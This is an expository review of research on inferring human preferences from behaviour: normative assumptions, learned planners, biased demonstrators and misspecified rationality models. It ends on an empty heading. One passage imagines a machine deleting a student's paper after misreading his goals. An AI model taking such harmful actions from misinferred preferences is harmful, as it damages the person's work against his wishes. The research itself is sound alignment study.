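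His reason is that machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, and a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Improving accuracy does not provide one, because a model that reproduces a mistake is more accurate than one that corrects it. Christiano therefore regards the model of human error as the main part of the problem, and he doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

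He also doubts that people are rational agents with some noise added. Evolution produced the brain as a tangle of interacting processes, and the most principled answer to what it optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values. This is also a problem for the defence of Occam's razor. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may not consist of a planner and a reward, and then someone would still have to decide which parts of it count as the person's goals.

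Christiano accepts that inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. He thinks the same approach probably fails for designing a city or running a company.

### Normative assumptions

Two planner-reward pairs with the same policy predict the same behaviour, so observing behaviour cannot show which pair is correct. Choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which in Bayesian terms is an adjustment to the prior over planners and rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning makes two such assumptions when it restricts the set of candidate rewards and assumes that the person acts near-optimally.

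In the paper's example, a contestant in a spelling competition gets a word wrong, curses, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. Most onlookers would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. But cursing and blushing are also behaviour, and any reward can be made compatible with them by choosing a suitable planner, so the onlookers must be assuming that signs of shame are evidence of failure. Asking people what they want also requires an assumption, because their answers are part of their policy. Armstrong and Mindermann expect simplicity to become useful again once the observer makes such an assumption, since it is simpler to suppose that shame means much the same thing on every occasion. They also warn against a crude version in which a machine would try to prevent people from showing shame.

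Evidence about how a person reaches decisions could also help. In another example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confident manner as a sign that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. An observer who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know what the steps in her reasoning refer to, which Armstrong and Mindermann point out is much harder for a human brain than for a program with labelled variables.

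People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They regard noisy rationality as too strong an assumption, because it ignores systematic bias, and simplicity as too weak. They hope that a small set of assumptions between the two would make it possible to infer the rest from data, and they mention an early attempt to learn the planner as a promising start.

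### Responses from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has examined which assumptions such an inference needs and how to obtain them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from not making the best choices shrinks towards zero in the long run (no regret), the behaviour in general reveals only the preferred action in each state. R_π contains the same information. It does not include how much worse the other actions are, which a machine would need to know whenever the preferred action was unavailable.

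*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes the stronger assumption of noisy rationality and derives a bound on the largest error in the inferred reward, which depends on how often the learner visited each state. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is unrealistic for people with limited abilities, since choosing with exactly the right probabilities would require knowing every action's value perfectly.

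In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) still accept the 2018 result and conclude that a method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data that include the rewards. Their method trains a neural network on many tasks with known rewards to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The behaviour may be clumsy or consist of gestures that indicate a goal without pursuing it. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

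This partly solves the problem that an observer sees a planner working on only one reward, because the training data show the same kind of behaviour under many known rewards. The method requires people to behave the same way in training and in later use. It also needs someone to supply the correct rewards for the training tasks. Supplying them is easy when a researcher has told people which object to pick up, but much harder when the rewards are what people want from their lives.

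## The 2019 experiment with known rewards and with near-optimality

An observer cannot separate what a person wants from how the person plans by behaviour alone, and so has to know something about one of the two beforehand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried both options. In their known-rewards method, the observer knows the reward function on some tasks and uses those tasks to learn the planner. In their near-optimality method, the observer knows no rewards but assumes the planner is close to optimal.

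The researchers wanted to avoid choosing a bias by hand, because the wrong choice can do a lot of damage. In their example, a student who expects a paper to take two weeks starts it a month before the deadline, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that he overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete the paper so that he could enjoy writing it again.

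### A planner that a network can learn

Both methods need a trainable planner. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, which Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Value Iteration Networks*. It imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies. On a grid where some squares carry rewards, value iteration starts by giving every square a value of zero. In each round, it scores every action on every square by adding the reward to the discounted value of the squares where the action may lead. Each square's highest score becomes its new value. Each round carries information about a reward one step further across the grid.

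An action on a grid leads at most to a neighbouring square, so a neural network can carry out a round with two operations that are common in image recognition. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, a 2024 work on planning for robots, writes them roughly as follows:

Qₖ(s,a) = Σ [ A(a,δ) × R(s+δ) + B(a,δ) × Vₖ₋₁(s+δ) ]

Vₖ(s) = max Qₖ(s,a)

The sum is over the squares s+δ in a small patch around s, and the maximum is over the actions. The weights A and B replace the transition probabilities of ordinary value iteration. Those probabilities follow from the rules of the grid, but training sets A and B, so the weights can represent a biased planner, such as one that underestimates the risk of slipping sideways. Gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the fit, can change the weights to match a person's behaviour. It can also adjust the rewards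 while the weights stay fixed.

The network only approximates real planning. Its weights are the same on every square, so they cannot represent a wall that blocks a move in one place. Tamar and colleagues found that their network still avoided walls by giving them very negative rewards in its internal map. The number of rounds also limits how far ahead the network can plan. In one experiment, Tamar and colleagues used 10 rounds for 8×8 grids and 20 for 16×16 grids. Shah and colleagues used 10 for 14×14 grids. Rohin Shah later said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that he thought 10 rounds were too few for the network to represent optimal planning exactly.

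### The two methods step by step

Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in all similar environments, so a single network has to account for the behaviour on every grid. Shah acknowledged in the interview that "the same way" is hard to define, because a planner with a separate rule for each grid is technically still one planner. He relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. The assumption also does not rule out the minimiser from the drinks example.

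The known-rewards method has two steps:

1. On the tasks with known rewards, give the network each grid and its rewards, and adjust the weights until the network's actions match the demonstrator's.
2. Freeze the weights. On each remaining task, adjust the rewards until the network's actions match the demonstrator's.

The near-optimality method has four:

1. Generate random grids with random rewards, and calculate the optimal policy for each.
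2. Train the network to imitate these policies.
3. Freeze the weights and infer a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards, as if the demonstrator were optimal.
4. Unfreeze the weights, and adjust them and the rewards together until the network's actions match the demonstrator's.

The near-optimality method uses the assumption about the planner only as a starting point, and the last step does not penalise the network for moving away from optimal planning. The strength of the assumption therefore depends on settings such as how long training runs and how large each adjustment is. When Filan raised this, Shah replied that the starting point was the first approach he had thought of. He agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control.

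### The simulated demonstrators

To check an inferred reward, a researcher has to know the true one, so Shah and colleagues simulated the demonstrators. Each random 14×14 grid had seven squares with non-zero rewards, some of them negative. There were six planners:

- **The optimal planner** makes no mistakes.
- **The naive hyperbolic discounter** overvalues rewards that are close and does not expect to be tempted. On the way to a large reward, it may stop at a smaller one and stay there.
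- **The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter** has the same weakness but foresees it, and may take a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
- **The myopic planner** looks only a short distance ahead and may never consider the best reward.
- **The overconfident planner** thinks the likeliest result of a move is even likelier than it is, so it takes short paths beside dangerous squares.
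- **The underconfident planner** makes the opposite error and takes long detours.

A second version of each planner added noise by applying the noisily rational rule to the planner's own, possibly biased, scores. This gave twelve demonstrators in all.

Each demonstrator supplied a policy for each of 8,000 tasks. A policy specifies behavior on every square, so it contains more information than a recording of one journey. The known-rewards method received the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks and had to infer them for the other 1,000. The near-optimality method received no true rewards for the demonstrator's tasks, but trained first on 7,000 simulated optimal policies. Both methods allowed any reward on any square and had no information that only seven squares mattered. They did not allow rewards for actions, which rules out the greedy pair used in the 2018 proof.

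Shah and colleagues scored each method by giving the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the planner collected. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational planner, froze it, and used it to infer rewards. These baselines have the same approximation errors as the methods that learn the planner, so comparing the two isolates the effect of learning the planner. All results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

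### What each assumption achieved

The table gives rewards as percentages of the maximum. The last two columns are averages of the published results for the individual demonstrators.

| Method | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
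| Start from an optimal planner, then train jointly | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Train jointly without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assume an optimal planner, with exact planning | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |

Without known rewards or an optimal start, the method did little better than choosing a reward at random, which would score about zero because positive and negative rewards roughly balance. The published score is 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, so either the inferred rewards did not depend on the behaviour at all or the table contains an error. Shah and colleagues also tried a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn instead of together. Without an optimal start, it averaged −3.9%, with different results for different demonstrators, so the evidence of failure does not depend on the 2.6% figures.

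In this experiment, either assumption was enough to prevent this failure. The known-rewards method is given some of the demonstrator's goals, so it can compare behaviour with them directly and assumes nothing about how rational the demonstrator is. The near-optimality method assumes almost nothing about goals, yet it came within about three points of the known-rewards method on average.

The known-rewards method needed much more information, though: seven labelled tasks for every task whose reward it had to infer. Shah told Filan that he had expected this information to help much more than it did. The method's whole advantage over the near-optimality method came from the noisy versions of the two hyperbolic discounters, where it scored 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 75.8% and 77.0%. On the other ten demonstrators, the near-optimality method scored slightly higher, at 88.4% to 87.7%. Shah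 and colleagues suggest that the near-optimality method benefits from an assumption that was correct for most of the demonstrators they tested. Known rewards would presumably help more with people who plan badly.

Learning the planner also gained little over choosing the better of the two standard assumptions. Assuming an optimal planner worked better for every noise-free demonstrator, and assuming a noisily rational planner worked better for every noisy one. An observer who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and chose accordingly, would have averaged 85.7%. The near-optimality method did about as well without that knowledge. Its main benefit was avoiding the worst results. For example, when the demonstrator was the noisy version of the optimal planner, assuming optimality scored 8.5%, while the near-optimality method scored 91.3%.

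### Good predictions with the wrong reward

In a second test, Shah and colleagues moved the walls, left the rewards where they were, and used each inferred planner and reward to predict the demonstrator's actions. Joint training without an optimal start gave the most accurate predictions for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for joint training with an optimal start. However, the rewards inferred without an optimal start were useless to a machine that tried to maximise them.

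The exact planner, by contrast, recovered nearly all of the reward from noise-free demonstrators but predicted only about a quarter of their actions, when guessing among the five available actions would get a fifth right. These accuracies are hard to interpret because several actions are often equally good. Still, they support Christiano's warning that improving a model's predictions is not the same as finding out what a person wants, since the method that predicted best was one of the two that failed to recover the reward.

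### Whether approximate planning outweighs the gain

Shah and colleagues claim in their abstract that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. As evidence, they report that an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward from the optimal demonstrator, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards method and 86.2% for the near-optimality method.

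The 86.2% figure appears to be a mistake. In the full results, it is the score of the variant that starts from an optimal planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. Shah and colleagues define the near-optimality method as joint training, which scored 88.5%. This reduces the gap to the exact planner from 11.9 points to 9.6, which is still substantial.

A bigger problem is that the exact planner also assumes optimality, and the comparison uses the one demonstrator for whom that assumption is true. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, well below both learning methods. It did very well on demonstrators without noise, even biased ones. With noise, it scored 8.7% on the optimal planner but still reached 92.1% on the underconfident planner.

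Compared with the exact planner, the network that makes the same assumption lost about nine points to approximation without noise, less than one point with noise, and five points overall. Learning the planner instead of assuming optimality gained 19 points overall with the near-optimality method and 22 or 23 with known rewards, almost entirely on noisy demonstrators. Learning gained almost nothing on average for noise-free demonstrators, so the claim in the abstract holds for them but not for the full set.

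Shah and colleagues could reply that nobody would assume perfect optimality for a noisy person. A fairer comparison would be with an exact planner that assumes noisy rationality, but their published results do not include one. The network that made that assumption averaged 79.7%. If exact planning improved it by nine points, it would reach about 89% and match the known-rewards method. If that guess is right, the loss from approximation would be about as large as the gain from learning, but not much larger.

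### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used no human data. Shah explained to Filan that, to score well, a method mostly had to find the square with the highest reward, because that square largely determined the best policy. A method could misjudge most of the other squares and still do well. This may also be why assuming optimality worked for biased demonstrators without noise. If they eventually reach the best square, an observer can identify it without understanding their route. When a person has many competing goals, there is no equivalent of that square to find.

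Each demonstrator also had the same bias on every task. Shah and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, since people probably use different mental shortcuts for different kinds of problems. Filan objected that many human biases are mistaken beliefs about the world, not errors in planning from accurate beliefs. The network can learn a distorted picture of how moves work, but it applies the same distortion to every grid, so it cannot easily represent someone who misunderstands one particular situation.

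Knowing the reward is difficult outside a simulation. Filan mentioned a method from economics in which researchers pay participants in lottery tickets. A second ticket adds as much to the chance of winning as the first, so two tickets should be worth twice as much as one, whatever the participant thinks of the prize. The researcher then knows the reward without having to know how much the participant values money. But this works only if the participant weighs probabilities correctly, which an overconfident participant does not, so the known reward already depends on an assumption about rationality.

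By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed that noisy rationality is a reasonable default. He considered the important requirements to be that every action has some probability and that better actions are more likely, and noisy rationality meets both. He still expected it to go wrong when people keep making the same mistake, because it would treat the mistake as something they wanted.

### Later methods that learn the planner

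Several later methods build in more knowledge of how people plan, so there is less to learn. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models a person who searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out part of it and then plans again. Such a person can fail by planning too little as well as by making random slips.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer from an agent's behaviour both its goal and how many search steps it uses to plan. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. Modelling the agent as a noisily rational planner cannot explain this, because such a planner's choices depend on how good an action is and not on how hard that is to work out.

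Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, where the agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' actions, compared with 20% for a noisily rational model. They suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards, which would mean that the method did not fully recover the goals even with the right kind of planner and nearly the right search depth. The test favoured the method because the agents planned in exactly the way it assumed.

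The researchers then used data from people playing chess and a game in which a speaker describes a colour so that a listener can pick it out from three. The method matched or beat noisily rational models, and the inferred effort was related to the players' skill and the difficulty of the task. In both games, however, the researchers knew what the players were trying to achieve, so the results are good evidence about how people plan when their goal is known but do not show that the method can discover an unknown goal.

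*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) also models people's behaviour given a known reward. Its model allows for systematic mistakes and adapts to a particular person over a short episode. The paper argues that if noisy rationality cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, it cannot be used to infer the right reward from behaviour. It predicts that a better model of people will improve reward inference, but leaves testing this to future work. Predicting behaviour from a known reward is at least a sounder test of a planner than the one joint training passed in 2019, because joint training could learn whatever reward suited its planner.

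More recent work addresses some of the limits of a single fixed bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on a theory that people save attention by planning with simplified models of the world, which comes closer to the mistakes Filan had in mind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for learning a person's suboptimality, however flexible, assume that the person's policy stays the same, which isn't true of someone still learning a task.

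*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models of human decisions found by two automated methods, DisCo and GeCCo. For a planning task, DisCo's model kept a mixture of planning ahead and repeating what had worked before, and added a tendency to avoid the previous first choice if it had gone unrewarded. GeCCo's model dropped the explicit weighting between planning and repetition, and had no term that directly captured the effect of the last outcome. An observer inferring a person's goals could therefore interpret the same switch after a failure as a habit when using DisCo's model, but as evidence about what the person wants when using GeCCo's.

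## Experiments that get the person's rationality wrong

Learning a person's planner takes data that observers rarely have, so most methods assume noisy rationality. Three studies have measured what happens when such an assumption is wrong. Most of their experiments use simulated people with known rewards, and the true reward is always of a kind that the observer allows, so the errors come from the assumed behaviour and not from a missing goal. However, each study uses a small or simple set of candidate rewards, which limits what its results show.

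### Building a biased person from the Bellman equation

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with the Bellman equation, the formula for Q values given in the first section, and changed one part of it at a time to produce each bias.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Use the noisily rational rule with parameter β | Random errors |
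| Transition probabilities | Raise each to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control if n is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Multiply each by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if negative |
| Reward | Replace its size with a logarithm and multiply losses by c | Blunted sensitivity to large amounts, and loss aversion if c is high |
| Sum of present and future reward | Replace the sum with a maximum | Judging an experience by its best moment |
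| Discounting | Lower γ, plan only h steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The parameter in each row sets the strength of the bias. For example, the driver in the first section finds the motorway clear on 80% of evenings. At n = 2 she plans as if it were clear on 94% of them, and at n = 0.1 on 53%.

The first tests used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the posterior exactly. Chan and colleagues scored the result by its log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, an observer who ignores the behaviour has a log loss of 4.16, and one who is nearly certain of a wrong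 candidate has a much higher loss.

### What the wrong planner costs

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every biased person as noisily rational, with β = 10. The posterior was sometimes so bad that the observer would have done better to keep the prior and ignore the behaviour. This mistake about the planner made the inference far worse than the biases themselves did when the observer modelled them correctly. For example, suppose a grid has a small reward nearby and a larger one further off. A person who plans only four steps ahead walks to the small reward because the larger one is beyond those four steps. The noisily rational model doesn't account for this limit, so the observer concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much to the person as the large one.

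An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often inferred the reward function much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. An observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other, confusing a low discount factor with a short planning horizon, also did better.

These results look much worse for the standard assumption than the 2019 experiment by Shah and colleagues, where an observer who assumed optimality still recovered most of the reward from biased demonstrators without noise. Part of the difference is that Shah and colleagues scored the reward a machine collected, which can be high even if most of the inferred numbers are wrong. Log loss penalizes any confident error about the reward, even one that wouldn't change what the machine does. So although the observer's beliefs were worse than the prior, a machine acting on them may do less badly.

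### Why mistakes can reveal more than perfect choices

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward function than an optimal one if the observer models the bias correctly, and they proved this for a case with one state and two actions. They had expected optimal people to be the easiest to learn from.

Suppose the motorway is better for the driver than the back road by an amount θ, and the observer thinks θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. An optimal driver takes the motorway every evening whichever value is true, so the probability of each value stays at one third however long the observer watches. A noisily rational driver with β = 1 takes it on 73% of evenings if θ is 1, on 88% if θ is 2 and on 95% if θ is 3. If she takes it on 88 evenings out of 100, the posterior probability that θ = 2 is 98%. She makes a mistake less often when it is worse for her,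 so the observer can estimate θ from how often she takes the back road.

The size of θ doesn't affect her best route until conditions change. If a new toll on the motorway lowers her reward by 1.5, she should switch to the back road if θ = 1 but not if θ = 2. Chan and colleagues prove a result of this kind, in which watching an optimal person never provides the information needed to act well in new conditions, but watching a noisily rational person does.

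The benefit depends on knowing β. An observer who wrongly assumed β = 2 would expect a driver with θ = 1 to take the motorway on 88% of evenings. After the same 100 evenings, that observer would give the true value, θ = 2, a probability of about two in a million. This is far below its prior probability, even though the same behaviour identified θ under the right planner.

Systematic biases can also make a person's reward easier to infer. In the random MDPs, every bias except the one that distorts gains and losses had at least one strength at which a correctly informed observer learned more than from an optimal person. The most informative was optimism with ω = 3.16. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones. Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern on a 5×5 icy grid with 25 candidate rewards. In one layout, an optimal person detours around a hole to reach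 a reward of 4, whether a second reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans five steps ahead goes for the second reward if it is worth anything, so their choice reveals its value.

Another experiment simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. Those who planned three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The typical probability given to the true reward, calculated from the log loss, was 0.50 for a horizon of three steps, 0.44 for five and 0.25 for seven. The seven-step result is no better than guessing among the four rewards.

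A second inference method, which searches for the single best-fitting reward, gave similar results. With a horizon of seven, the inferred reward barely resembled the true one (a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical in direction), but a car that optimised it still achieved 86% of the best possible score. The search started from the true weights, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works.

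Short-sightedness helped in the merging task because it made the driver behave differently under the goals that the observer wanted to tell apart. If the candidates had differed in how much the driver minded being close to other cars, the same short horizon might not have helped. The experiments, which used 64, 25 and 4 candidates, show that a bias can be informative, but they give little evidence of how often a real person's biases would be informative about the many goals that person might have. Chan and colleagues note that an observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, but only a rough one to do better than assuming noisy rationality. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which nobody had tested.

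### Why overestimating β does more harm

Chan and colleagues kept β at 10 whenever they assumed noisy rationality. Ghosal and colleagues examined how much of the damage an observer can avoid by choosing β carefully. Their simulated people moved around a 10×10 grid of coloured squares. Each reward function gave a value to each of four colours, and the candidate set held 1,000 such functions, all scaled to the same length. The set covers colour preferences quite finely but leaves out every other kind of goal, such as a dislike of turning.

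The people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping a robot partway along one. To estimate β, the observer first received five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. The observer then received five more about an unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than moving at random.

An observer who assumed β = 1 did badly when people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, but the assumption did little harm when people were more rational, so overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. When people were much noisier, an observer who used the estimated β did nearly as well as one who knew the true value.

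One reason is that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, as the drinks example illustrated. Ghosal and colleagues also show that a higher assumed β makes the observer more confident, until in the limit each choice becomes a hard constraint. An observer who overestimates β will therefore be very confident in conclusions drawn from the person's mistakes.

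They also argue that a low β is safe because, if a person is optimal, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, and the claim is not true in general. For example, a guest who likes tea best and coffee half as much will choose tea. A reward function that gives tea the same value but coffee none makes that choice more likely at every β above zero, because it makes coffee a less likely choice. The evidence that underestimating β does little harm therefore comes mainly from the simulations, where a low β did not increase regret but did increase the error in the inferred colour values.

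Ghosal and colleagues also tested people whose planning doesn't fit any value of β, using biases from Chan and colleagues with added noise. Estimating β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who judge a route by its best moment. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with the estimated β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases.

Estimating β did not help with optimistic people, because the best-fitting β varied from one reward to another. A value estimated on known rewards therefore did not work for the unknown one. When people were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no candidate reward explained their behaviour well at any β. The noisily rational model could closely fit extremely short-sighted people, but it fitted them about equally well with every candidate reward, so their behaviour did not show which one was true.

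A fixed β also poorly describes someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models such a person as noisily rational about her current estimate of each action's value, and assumes that these estimates approach the true values over time. Her early mistakes then come from wrong estimates as well as noise, so a β that fits her later choices would overstate how well her early ones reflect what she wants.

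### The study with seven people

In a user study, seven people demonstrated routes on the coloured grid with the arrow keys. The marker moved six times a second and kept moving in its last direction if they pressed nothing. They had no time limit for comparisons. Each person worked with five rewards, and Ghosal and colleagues inferred each reward using a β estimated from the other four.

Estimating β gave significantly better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which the participants answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The averages pool 35 trials, five from each person. If the significance tests also pooled the trials, they treated trials from the same person as independent, and the p-values are too low. The study supports estimating β, but it did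 not compare overestimates with underestimates. It also assigned the participants goals instead of letting them pursue their own.

### When comparisons reveal more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative kind of feedback only when the person is fairly rational. A demonstration can be informative because the person picks one route out of all possible routes. At low values of β, however, a comparison between two well-chosen routes gave the observer more information, even though the person was equally rational in both tasks.

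In a demonstration, people can choose anything, but many of their options reveal little about their reward, and a noisy person often chooses one of those. A comparison can leave these options out, but it tests only one difference between the candidate rewards. If the robot does not yet know which difference matters, it will often offer two options that the person values equally. Demonstrations avoid that problem, and the higher β is, the less often people give uninformative ones.

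The assumed β therefore affects both which questions a robot asks and how it interprets the answers. In one simulation, people were almost random when demonstrating (β = 0.1) and very reliable when comparing (β = 10). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both lost more from asking for the wrong kind of feedback than from misreading the answers. In another simulation, people's true β values were between 0.1 and 1, and they were most rational when demonstrating. A robot that assumed β = 10 lost more from misreading the answers.

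### When the robot is wrong about the options

An observer can have the right β and still misjudge which options a person had. In the drinks example, a host who did not know that the juice had run out gave the guest's true goal a probability of 0.002. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because their bright packaging makes them the only ones she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that she likes bright packaging and high prices.

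They classified such errors by how the robot's list of options overlaps with the person's, and by whether the person could choose the best option on either list. They left out cases where the person chooses an option missing from the robot's list, because the robot can then detect its error and fall back on a safe policy.

Freedman and colleagues ran their simulations on four 20×20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The true reward depended on contact with lava, reaching the goal and each step taken. They fixed the value of the goal at 2 and varied the other two weights around a circle, so the candidate rewards included some that favored touching lava. The simulated person always chose the best route on her own list. The regret in the table is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's true options, averaged over 24 cases for each kind of error.

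| Code in the paper | Robot's list of options | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's options and others | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the person's options and others | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's options and others | Only the robot's list | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some of the person's options and others | Only the robot's list | 2.06 |

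The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to what it did. If the person could choose the best option, the errors also did little harm on average. They could still hurt or help in individual cases, with regret ranging from −1.1 to 1.2 when the lists only partly overlapped.

Freedman and colleagues explain part of this with a symmetry argument. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists. If one list is hers and the robot assumes the other, the robot does worse by some amount than if it knew her list. If the lists are swapped, it does better by the same amount. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero. Real errors are unlikely to be this balanced, because designers usually assume that people can do more than they can.

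The severe error occurs only when the robot's list of options includes better ones that the person lacked and omits worse ones that she rejected. Suppose she has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot does not know about the other bad route and believes that shorter routes with less lava were available, it sees her choose the longest route with the most lava. It then infers that she likes lava and long walks, which is the opposite of the truth. The largest regret from this error was 24.7. That single case accounts for half of the total regret behind the average of 2.06, so the typical severe error is much smaller than the average suggests.

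If Freedman and colleagues had restricted the possible goals by excluding rewards for touching lava, no mistake about the options could have led the robot to infer such a reward. The robot might still have made other errors, such as concluding that the person hardly minded lava.

A fifth grid involved a more realistic error. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot believed that she had also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because of that one route, the robot misread her long walk through lava and had a regret of 0.67.

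### Whether to assume more options or fewer

Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot err towards a long list of options, which makes the list less likely to omit the worse options that the person rejected. They also point out that when the list was too long and the person had the best option, the robot did slightly better than with perfect knowledge. But that advantage, 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases, is far too small to distinguish from chance.

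Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider people who control a robot arm with a joystick and cannot make it do what they want. Suppose the best a user can do is spill three quarters of a cup of coffee. A robot that assumes the user could have spilled none will infer that the user wants to spill coffee.

When people are perfectly rational, a robot with too long a list of options is overconfident and can provably become certain of the wrong reward. A robot with too short a list is too cautious. At worst it learns nothing, which happens when one option on the list is the best choice under every reward.

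Freedman and colleagues found the reverse in their simulations when the person had the best option. Robots with short lists were overconfident, and robots with long lists were too cautious. The two results can both be correct, because the effect of an extra option depends on what it is. Suppose a guest takes tea when the host has only tea and coffee, and the host considers the goals "tea only", "coffee only" and "juice only" with β at 3. The host then gives "tea only" a probability of 0.64. If the host wrongly believes that juice was also available, the probability rises to 0.91, since the guest seems to have rejected juice. If the host instead wrongly believes that there was a second, equally good tea, it falls to 0.56, since a tea drinker would then have taken the other tea half the time. A nearly equal alternative weakens the evidence in this way when the robot assumes noise, but not when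 it assumes perfect rationality. Freedman and colleagues' simulations assumed noise, and the robot's list may have contained many similar routes.

The recommendations are also more similar than they seem. A robot cannot rely on people to demonstrate their bad options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over, the chance of seeing it turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their robot therefore generates alternatives to each demonstration, either by distorting it slightly or by working out what would have happened if the user had given fewer commands or changed them less often. Most of these alternatives are worse than the demonstration, which helps the robot infer what the user was trying to achieve. A long list of everything the person could have done also includes those worse options, so both approaches avoid the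 severe error.

Unlike the invented list, the long list includes better options that the person could not reach. On this point, Freedman and colleagues' results support Jonnavittula and Losey, because a list that contained all of the person's options plus a better one had an average regret of 0.23, and the same kind of error caused the failure in the fifth grid.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested their method with ten students, who used a simple joystick to show a robot arm how to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker and carry a cup of coffee. The candidate rewards were all weighted sums of known features. Their method inferred the weights more accurately, and with lower regret, than Bayesian IRL that assumed users could have chosen any possible route. It also did better than a method that used only distorted versions of the demonstrations. However, they designed all three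 tasks so that users could not perform them properly, so the study does not show whether the method would "correct" a skilled user who tilts the cup slightly on purpose.

### Tests with people and language models in 2025 and 2026

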